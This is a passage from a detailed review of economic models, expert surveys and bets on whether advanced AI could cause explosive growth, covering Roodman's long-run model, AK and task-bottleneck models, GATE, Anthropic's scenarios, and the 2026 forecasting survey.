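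Roodman tested how much these errors might matter. He multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and the median date moved from 2047 to 2043. Dividing by the same factor instead moved the date to 2050. The date therefore depends little on whether ancient output was high or low overall. The test is less informative about errors that differ from century to century, because it moves all the figures in the same direction.

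In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano gave a simple argument that growth accelerated before the industrial revolution. World output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have multiplied by about 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years, but the estimates put the true increase at about 50-fold. No plausible error in the oldest figures could explain that gap. But he acknowledged that the figure for AD 1 could be off by 50%. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate over the earlier 10,000 years would imply roughly a hundredfold increase, which is not far from the estimates. The case for acceleration in that period rests largely on the AD 1 estimate, and the climate researchers whose error margins Roodman borrowed put the uncertainty around that date at 75% either way.

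When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population before 1700, his range for B was −0.2 to 0.5. That includes zero, which means no acceleration, and 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate for output, so the data before 1700 are hardly enough to tell the two apart.

### One acceleration or several

Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that history consists of separate eras with different kinds of growth. Hunter-gatherers could not accumulate much capital because they moved around. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, and their growth came mainly from clearing land and spreading better crops. Industrial societies had coal, formal research and far more education. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters describes all three.

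He also cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of how the industrial revolution began. Trade had made wages in England unusually high, and coal was unusually cheap there, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. In this account the timing depended on local conditions, which no equation for world output includes. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas also allowed the population of Europe and Asia to grow much faster. This was a one-time gain, which a forecaster could have mistaken for part of a long-run trend.

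Christiano objects that a long list of differences between eras does not explain a sudden jump unless there is some reason they all changed together. Garfinkel replies that historians broadly agree the changes did happen together, whatever the reason. Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes, and his own tests support it for the nineteenth century. But he points out that Hanson's version, with its separate modes, also forecasts an enormous acceleration.

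The practical difference is smaller than the debate suggests. Christiano treats acceleration as an event that can happen at any time, with a substantial probability during each doubling of the economy. This gives recent decades a lot of weight, because world output has doubled about two and a half times since 1973 without growth speeding up, slightly more than it did between AD 1 and 1700. On this view, a change that took many centuries to arrive in the ancient world should have had a fair chance of arriving by now. Christiano still thinks acceleration is more likely than not to resume eventually, but he thinks historical extrapolation supports no more than "maybe, maybe not" in the near future.

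### Falling fertility and harder research

Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy explains why growth accelerated for so long and why the acceleration ended. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then richer people began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. Theories in which growth comes from ideas imply that growth should stop rising soon afterwards, and growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since about 1900.

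The change in fertility is the most convincing explanation of why Roodman's equation has overpredicted growth in recent decades. The equation contains only output, so it makes the same prediction whether extra output leads to more people or to higher incomes. According to Davidson, the equation describes history before fertility changed and would apply again only if something else, such as AI systems that do research, replaced a growing population.

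Roodman's partial answer is that extra output can pay for research even if it does not lead to more people, and the world spends far more on research than it did in 1900. But ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Roodman used American data for 1930–2015 to estimate how fast the returns to research decline, and his formula converts that estimate to a B of about 0.15. With growth at 3%, projected output would then reach infinity in about 220 years, compared with 60 years at a B of 0.55.

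His theoretical model still explodes eventually in this case, because returns would have to decline about three times as steeply to prevent it. But a forecast for 2250 doesn't help someone planning for this century. Whether B is nearer 0.15 or 0.55 depends on whether the last 85 years or the last 12,000 are the better guide, and we can't tell which from the data.

### Physical limits and instability

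Output can't become infinite, and none of these authors thinks it will. Roodman explains that the infinity arises partly because the equation treats invention as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions arrive in steps and take time to spread. Allowing for this removes the infinity, but the predicted output is still extremely large.

Energy sets a firmer limit, because the economy ultimately runs on what it can draw from the sun and the Earth's interior. But humanity uses only about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If energy use rose in line with output, growth of 30% a year could continue for about 35 years before humanity used all of that sunlight. Physical limits are therefore a strong argument only against long explosions. Practical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build power stations, would presumably limit growth much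 earlier.

Roodman also simulated an economy that uses up its natural resources. In his original simulation, resources were fixed and output exploded. When he instead let production deplete resources that renewed slowly, the take-off came about a thousand years earlier, but it destroyed the resources almost at once and output fell to nearly zero. He considers this scenario unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran out. He used it to show that the feedback that produces an explosion can also produce a collapse.

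Roodman therefore reads his result mainly as a sign of instability. Growth does not stabilize in the equations that best fit the long record, and the equations in which it does stabilize don't explain why growth accelerated in the past. He expects some kind of economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, but he doesn't present 2047 as a date to plan around.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman adds that giving his model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the expected size of the future economy infinite. This is mathematically correct but a poor guide to decisions. With a 1% weight on his model and 99% on steady growth, the chance of an explosion this century is only about 1%. The expected value is infinite because his equation puts no limit on output. Any physical limit would make it finite, and the result would then depend mostly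 on the limit chosen.

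## Growth models of advanced AI

Davidson's explanation of why growth stopped accelerating also suggests how it could accelerate again. Once richer people had fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people and extra ideas. AI systems that can do people's work could restore this feedback, because companies can build more of them whenever they have the money. Economists have since turned Davidson's 2021 argument into quantitative models. In these models, machines that replace workers let an economy reinvest its output without running short of labour, and AI that does research speeds up invention.

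### Machines that replace workers

Adding machines to today's economy brings diminishing returns, because people have to run them. Suppose that labour receives 60% of income and the capital stock is worth three years of output. In the standard growth model, doubling the capital with the same workers multiplies output by only 2^0.4 = 1.32, so yearly output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 to 0.22. If people save 25% of output, investment is 5.5% of the capital stock. About 5% of the stock wears out every year, so nearly all the investment replaces worn-out capital and growth from adding machines almost stops.

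If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles. Output Y is then proportional to capital K:

Y = A × K

Here A is the ratio of output to capital. If s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, then growth is

g = s × A − δ

If an economy with an output of 100 and a capital stock of 300 saves 25 and loses 15 to depreciation, its capital grows by 10, or 3.3%, and its output grows at the same rate. A second economy with the same output but a capital stock of 100 saves 40 and loses 5, so it grows 35%. The table gives yearly growth for other combinations, all with 5% depreciation.

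| Share saved | A = 1/3 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 35% | 75% |
| 60% | 15% | 55% | 115% |

Replacing every worker is therefore not enough for explosive growth. With 25% saving and an output-to-capital ratio (A) of 1/3, a fully automated economy grows about as fast as the world does now. Explosive growth also needs high saving, or machines that produce their own value in output within a year or so. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. With A at 2, that would require saving a little over half of output. Ratios this high are more plausible for factories that build machines than for a whole economy, which also needs houses and roads.

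In the 1980s, economists developed models in which capital does not have diminishing returns, to explain why rich countries keep growing, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this kind of theory to AI in 2023 and identified three sources of explosive growth. First, AI workers could restore increasing returns to scale, because a larger workforce also produces more ideas. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. If the effective workforce doubled in a year, labour's share were 60% and nothing else changed, output would rise about 50%. Third, automating much of the economy within a short period would raise output sharply, even if growth slowed afterwards.

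They examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation, and concluded that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth.

### AI that does research

Ideas seem to get harder to find, so each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. But if AI does the research, each improvement in AI also increases the amount of research done. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible.

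Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, expresses this as a return, r, which is how many times the capacity for AI research doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI doubles. In the long run, each doubling of total research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r−1). Tadepalli's best estimate of the return on efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, is 1.07, so each doubling would speed up progress by 5%. His 95% range runs from 0.45, which would slow progress by a third at each doubling, to 2.52, which would nearly triple its speed. The share of research tasks that AI can do must also rise fast enough, because the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up. His estimate of this second return is 3.45, well above 1, but the range extends down to 0.60.

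This loop concerns software on a fixed number of chips, and faster software progress is not the same as faster GDP growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, advances in one field help other fields, and higher output funds more research. A combination of loops like these can have a threshold. Suppose an extra 10 units of output fund investment and research that later raise output by another 6. Those 6 lead to 3.6 more, and so on, and the total gain approaches 25, including the first 10. If the first 10 units led to 10.5 more, each gain would be larger than the last, and the total would grow without limit.

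Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite output within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review article on the same research, reports that automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth if automation is equal in all sectors. Hardware research matters most because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of other fields.

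These low thresholds depend heavily on historical estimates of how quickly returns diminish, and also on how well automated work can substitute for the work that people still do. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, so the main question is how fast it will advance. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theoretical literature, are more cautious about automating research. They conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

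### Bottlenecks

An economy consists of many tasks, and more of one is usually a poor substitute for another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit total output.

Consider an economy with many equally important tasks, all done by people, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. AI then becomes able to do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If the displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks, output doubles and then stops rising. If they all move, output quadruples. The growth rate along the way depends on how long the change takes.

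| Time taken | Workers stay put (output doubles) | Workers move (output quadruples) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14.9% a year | 32% a year |
| 15 years | 4.7% a year | 9.7% a year |

The same bottleneck is thus compatible with growth of 5% and above 30%. In each case the burst ends when automation ends, whereas in the Y = AK economy fast growth continues until a physical resource runs out.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how such "weak links" have worked in practice. In their data, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation raises growth by moving more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have missed 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to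 2023. These results depend on unusually uncertain data about which tasks had been automated each year. Jones and Tonetti got those data by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth in this second scenario still reaches only 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but objects that innovation in their model improves all tasks in the same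 general way. Companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, the most valuable tasks to automate. This is a good objection, although research can't remove some bottlenecks, such as legal approval.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate in 2024, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.7 points from the same formula, which multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost savings on that work. If AI affects 5% of work by value and cuts its cost by 15%, the total gain is 0.75%, or under 0.1 points a year over ten years. If it affects 25% and cuts costs by 30%, the gain is 7.5%, or about 0.7 points a year. The formula suits modest improvements because it includes no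 feedback from higher output to more machines or more research. It therefore can't produce an acceleration, and a small estimate from it is weak evidence that the feedback is small.

### GATE and Anthropic's scenarios

GATE, a model released in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, also has bottlenecks between tasks but gives far higher growth. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to the value in other models. In Potlogea and Ho (2025), *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. Growth is this high mainly because AI labour expands quickly, through more and better chips and better algorithms.

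Potlogea and Ho regard the model's default results as too aggressive and call its 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They added three factors that slow growth: developers can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

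Investment drives much of this. In GATE, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of its output, because AI could take over work for which people now earn around $50 trillion a year. Adding the first two brakes lowers that share only to about 15%. Actual investment was a small fraction of the $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Either investors have badly undervalued AI, or they know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

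The AI company Anthropic published a more detailed model of the United States up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model uses an elasticity of 0.5 and divides workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects directly, and all others. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. The dollar figures are in 2025 prices and come from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*

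| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Brings gradual gains comparable to the internet's | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | Is able to do half of all knowledge work, but companies use it for only part of that | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | Outperforms people at most knowledge work and spreads rapidly | $44.4 trillion | +32% |

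In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, but only towards the end. If the economy without AI grew 2% a year, growth would average about 8% from 2025 to 2030. By 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Faster research contributes almost nothing to this. It raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Korinek also co-authored the 2026 paper in which the research loops lead to infinite output within six years, so the two results differ because of their assumptions, not because economists disagree.

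The 15% comes from the rapid automation of office work, which can happen only once. The model stops at 2030, largely because it doesn't include advances in robotics. Without them, growth would presumably slow once AI had taken over most cognitive tasks. The scenario is therefore evidence about how fast growth could become in a single year, but it provides little evidence about whether a new growth regime would last.

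The next table sets the models side by side.

| Model | Growth | What the result mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points a year extra | Few tasks affected, no feedback |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra | More tasks affected, no feedback |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | 2.5% by 2075 | Slow automation, strong bottlenecks |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything like computing | 13% by 2040 | Faster automation, strong bottlenecks |
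| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% by 2030 | Very fast automation of office work |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | over 20% with 30% of tasks automated | Huge investment in AI labour |
| Davidson and colleagues | infinite output within six years | Strong research loops |

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI could cause explosive growth in theory. They show that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers produces it. They are also very optimistic about the technology. Yet they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and think that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet money on a version of this view. They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

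1. AI automates work fast and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then grows explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. If output of automated goods grows 50% a year and people spend 40% of their money on them, this adds about 20 percentage points to GDP growth. If the goods become so cheap that people spend only 10% on them, it adds 5. Spending would shift to things that people still produce or that stay scarce, such as personal care or land. For example, the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy, as Imas describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*.

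The five conditions are not independent. For example, if AI automates research quickly, it probably automates other work quickly too. If each condition had a 70% chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore probably be higher than the 17% that independence would imply. Some models also don't need all five. GATE gives growth above 20% with no general growth in productivity, and Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% with almost no contribution from research, so the fifth condition is unnecessary for a few years of double-digit growth, though it matters more for growth that lasts. The conditions about buyers and cyber damage are harder to dismiss, because these models assume that both hold.

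Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. If people become twice as rich in 15 years, growth is 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless use of percentages, but it relies on people having good intuitions about how rich a country can become. Few people in China in 1978, for example, would have thought the country's later growth plausible.

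Those who expect explosive growth mostly dispute the first condition. A month before Moll and Imas wrote, Binder argued that once AI can do people's cognitive work, robots will proliferate and physical work will not be a bottleneck for long. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a more gradual change, with physical industry accelerating later and more slowly than AI research. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI software, and building a robot that builds robots takes longer than copying a program. If the delay is ten years or more, Moll and Imas could be right about the period they discuss and Binder could be right about the eventual growth rate.

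### Recessions, busts and other swings

Except for Roodman's, these models have no recessions or random good and bad years, so growth follows a smooth path once the assumptions are set. Roodman's equation has random shocks, but they are far too large for the modern economy. Tadepalli's simulations vary the assumptions between runs, and GATE's option for uncertain investors concerns how much work AI will ever be able to do, so neither adds yearly shocks. Korinek and colleagues state that they leave out business cycles, financial disruption, politics and catastrophic risks, and that any of these could be important in any scenario.

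The Y = AK model implies that swings in investment would matter more in an automated economy. Suppose the economy with 35% growth has a financial crisis and saving halves, from 40% to 20%, for one year. Growth that year falls to 15%, and output stays 15% below its old path permanently. In today's economy, halving an investment rate of 25% for a year would lower productive capacity by only about 1.7%. But at 35% growth, a 15% loss would set the economy back by about six months.

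Weak demand could do more harm than that. Imas worked through an example in which workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners of capital spend 20%. People also spend 38 units regardless of income. If workers receive 60% of income, the average share of extra income spent is 62%, and output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise the fixed spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average share spent falls to 23.5%, and output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

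The same formula gives an output of 82 for Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which workers receive 45% of income, whereas Korinek and colleagues have a gain of 32% for the same scenario. Fixed spending would have to rise 28%, from 38 to 48.5, to keep output at 100. The calculation exaggerates the problem because it assumes that money the owners don't spend disappears instead of financing investment.

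Imas also considered a version with investment. Keeping output at 100 would require raising investment from 15% to more than 50% of output. He finds that unrealistic, and output settles at about 37 instead. But the fastest versions of Y = AK also require saving and investing half of output. Savings on that scale would cause a slump if investors saw no use for them, and explosive growth if investors used them to build machines that build machines. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on investors' expectations during the transition, which are hard to predict.

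Imas thinks shrinking output is unlikely. In most versions of the scenario, workers' share of income would have to fall a long way, people tend to find new things to want, and governments would probably step in, for example by giving everyone a stake in a sovereign wealth fund. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

The investment research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI cuts white-collar jobs and company profits so fast that by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the US stock market has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*, objects that there is not enough computing capacity for AI to spread that quickly, and that the scenario underestimates how much AI would stimulate the economy and unrealistically assumes the government does nothing.

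A bust could also occur if AI arrives too slowly for its investors. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece by an Oxford economist, puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and treats a crash as certain, with losses to retirement savings and consumer confidence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) is more conditional, reporting that productivity may need to nearly triple for the spending to pay off. In GATE, however, the same investment is far too small. Timing could reconcile the two views. At a cost of capital of 8%, an investor who gets paid ten years late needs more than twice as much money back, so a company could be right about AI's eventual returns and still go bankrupt because they come too late.

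Nobody has estimated how much the risk of cyber damage would affect growth. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that large technology companies used Anthropic's Mythos model to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities within a month, and predicts that major attacks will cause stock market shocks. Cyber risk might reduce growth most by making companies reluctant to let AI run their systems, which would slow automation.

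Governments could deliberately slow AI-driven growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, says that intense regulation could be enough to prevent a massive acceleration, though the incentives to develop and use AI make this less likely. Political decisions can be sudden. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. No growth model can forecast such a decision, and a country with millions of newly unemployed office workers could make more drastic ones.

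### A mechanism known in advance

Forecasters have more information about AI than they had before most earlier changes in growth regime. In 1700, nobody had a theory of how world growth could increase tenfold. Economists later tested reforms and political changes as signals of growth accelerations, and these were mostly false alarms. Researchers have already described how AI could speed up growth, and they can measure some of the inputs. Forethought reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends increase the amount of AI work a dollar buys at least 2.8-fold a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of the software and research tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

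Better measurement has not yet made forecasts precise, even for the part of the process with the most data. In Tadepalli's simulations, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI software occurs in 49% of runs. It occurs in 0% of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined, but published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. Researchers can at least work on narrowing that range, which they cannot do for the date of the next oil blockade.

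The step from better AI to higher GDP is even less certain. The IMF could estimate the volume and price of Guyana's oil, yet the growth forecast for the first year almost tripled between two reviews. AI's work has no comparable price, because its price depends on how much of it the economy can absorb. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, also points out that the outlook for American technology and investment was good in the late 1960s, yet growth slumped after 1970.

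Economists also disagree about how far to trust a model outside the conditions for which they built it. They have had decades of data to correct models of growth at 2%, but nobody has ever tested one at 30%. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 study, noted that growth at the frontier has risen by about 3 percentage points over history and never by 30. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent warned that a simplification that is harmless in normal times may cause problems when a model is used outside the setting it was designed to explain. Besiroglu answered that growth is much faster today than before the industrial revolution, and was probably much faster in early farming societies than among hunter-gatherers, so an acceleration of this size might be something of a historical norm. He was comparing multiples, while Jones counted percentage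 points.

The evidence so far doesn't show which model is closest. Almost all of the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects of AI on the labour market to date are consistent with both a modest future and the first years of an extreme one.

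## Expert forecasts and bets on AI-driven growth

A growth model can show what follows from assumptions about AI, but someone has to judge which assumptions are realistic. Economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters have recently put numbers on their judgements, and a few have bet money on them. Long-term interest rates provide another estimate. They should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because those people have less reason to save.

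### The 2026 survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent eight hours on the questions on average. They forecast average GDP growth for 2025–29 and for 2045–49, first taking everything into account and then for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030:

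- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, so participants could assume that companies would be slow to use it. Participants estimated the chance that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the closest match to reality. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The economists' 14% includes outcomes where AI can't do everything in the rapid description but that scenario is still the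 closest match. Similarly, a world with less progress than in the slow scenario would still count as slow.

The table gives the median forecast of yearly growth. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29, everything considered | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, everything considered | 2045–49, rapid AI |
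|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2% to 5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (up to 6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0% to 6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

Growth of 3.5% would be fast for the United States today, but the country averaged 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast was close to 30%, even for a world in which AI had outperformed people at most tasks for fifteen years or more.

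The economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with, which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. More recent forecasts are also slightly lower. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) puts growth at 2.1% to 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029. Large Wall Street banks expect growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, mainly because growth in AI investment is passing its peak, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *华尔街集体预警* (2026).

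The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the chances they gave each scenario produces 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Changing the growth they expect under rapid progress could move that forecast more than changing the chance they give it. If they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise only to 3.3%. If they kept the chance of rapid progress at 14% but expected 30% growth in that case, it would rise to 6.2%.

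*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, describes the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains from AI. Some economists also thought rapid AI progress could reduce GDP by putting many people out of work or causing social unrest. The fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

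Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. They reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which changed the results little. But reweighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between economists who will spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who won't.

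The institute ran another survey in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that roughly four in five members of each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030. The question was not about GDP, so the answers are consistent with growth of either 2% or 4%. They are much harder to reconcile with the $44 trillion economy that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described as possible by 2030.

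### Disagreement about AI and about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The table gives a selection.

| Estimate | Effect on yearly growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15 points | Companies eventually automate 23% of the tasks that AI could do |
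| OECD (2024) | +0.25 to 0.6 points | AI saves 30% of costs on the tasks it is used for |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, and most businesses adopt it |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | growth of 18% | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, Epoch AI's model | growth of 30% | Enormous investment in computing, most tasks automated within two decades |

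The estimates are not fully comparable. Some are for productivity and others for GDP, and several come from a scenario that the researchers did not consider likely. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek would expect similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. The estimates in the table rise with the share of work that AI takes over, which gives this view some support. Karger and colleagues tested the claim with their survey and reached the opposite conclusion.

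The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance in growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
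| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Only the second and last rows measure disagreement, and the effect of AI on the economy accounts for about fifty times as much of it as the pace of AI progress. The pattern was similar for other outcomes, such as employment and wealth inequality, and for 2045–49. Most of the variance, however, came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

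The fifty-to-one ratio depends heavily on who answered. Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress can add much to the variance only if forecasters think the pace makes a large difference to growth, and these economists did not. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts is 1.49 points, so the variance is 2.2. The two rows about which scenario will happen make up about 5% of this, which corresponds to a gap of only about one point between growth with and without rapid AI progress. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points, uncertainty about the scenario would have contributed about 12 to the variance, more than five times as much as everything else together.

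Two features of the method also push the result in the same direction. Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above 10%, so the cap removes much of the disagreement about explosive growth. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one participant may have imagined AI that only just met the description while another imagined far more capable AI. The calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was small, because participants' written explanations mostly described similar kinds of progress.

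Despite these problems, the survey is good evidence against Cunningham's claim as a general rule. Korinek and Suh's model gives growth of 18% when AI can do all work, while the median economist expects 3.5% in a world where AI surpasses people at most of it. These descriptions of AI differ too little to explain a fivefold gap in growth. Most of the gap must come from how fast companies adopt AI and how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, two of the main assumptions on which growth models differ. A separate panel in February 2026 thought the rapid scenario more likely than this survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Cunningham's explanation works better for the lower half of his table, where researchers use similar formulas with different shares of affected work.

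### The August 2026 bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, a sceptic about double-digit growth, offered on X to bet against it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the agreed terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier.

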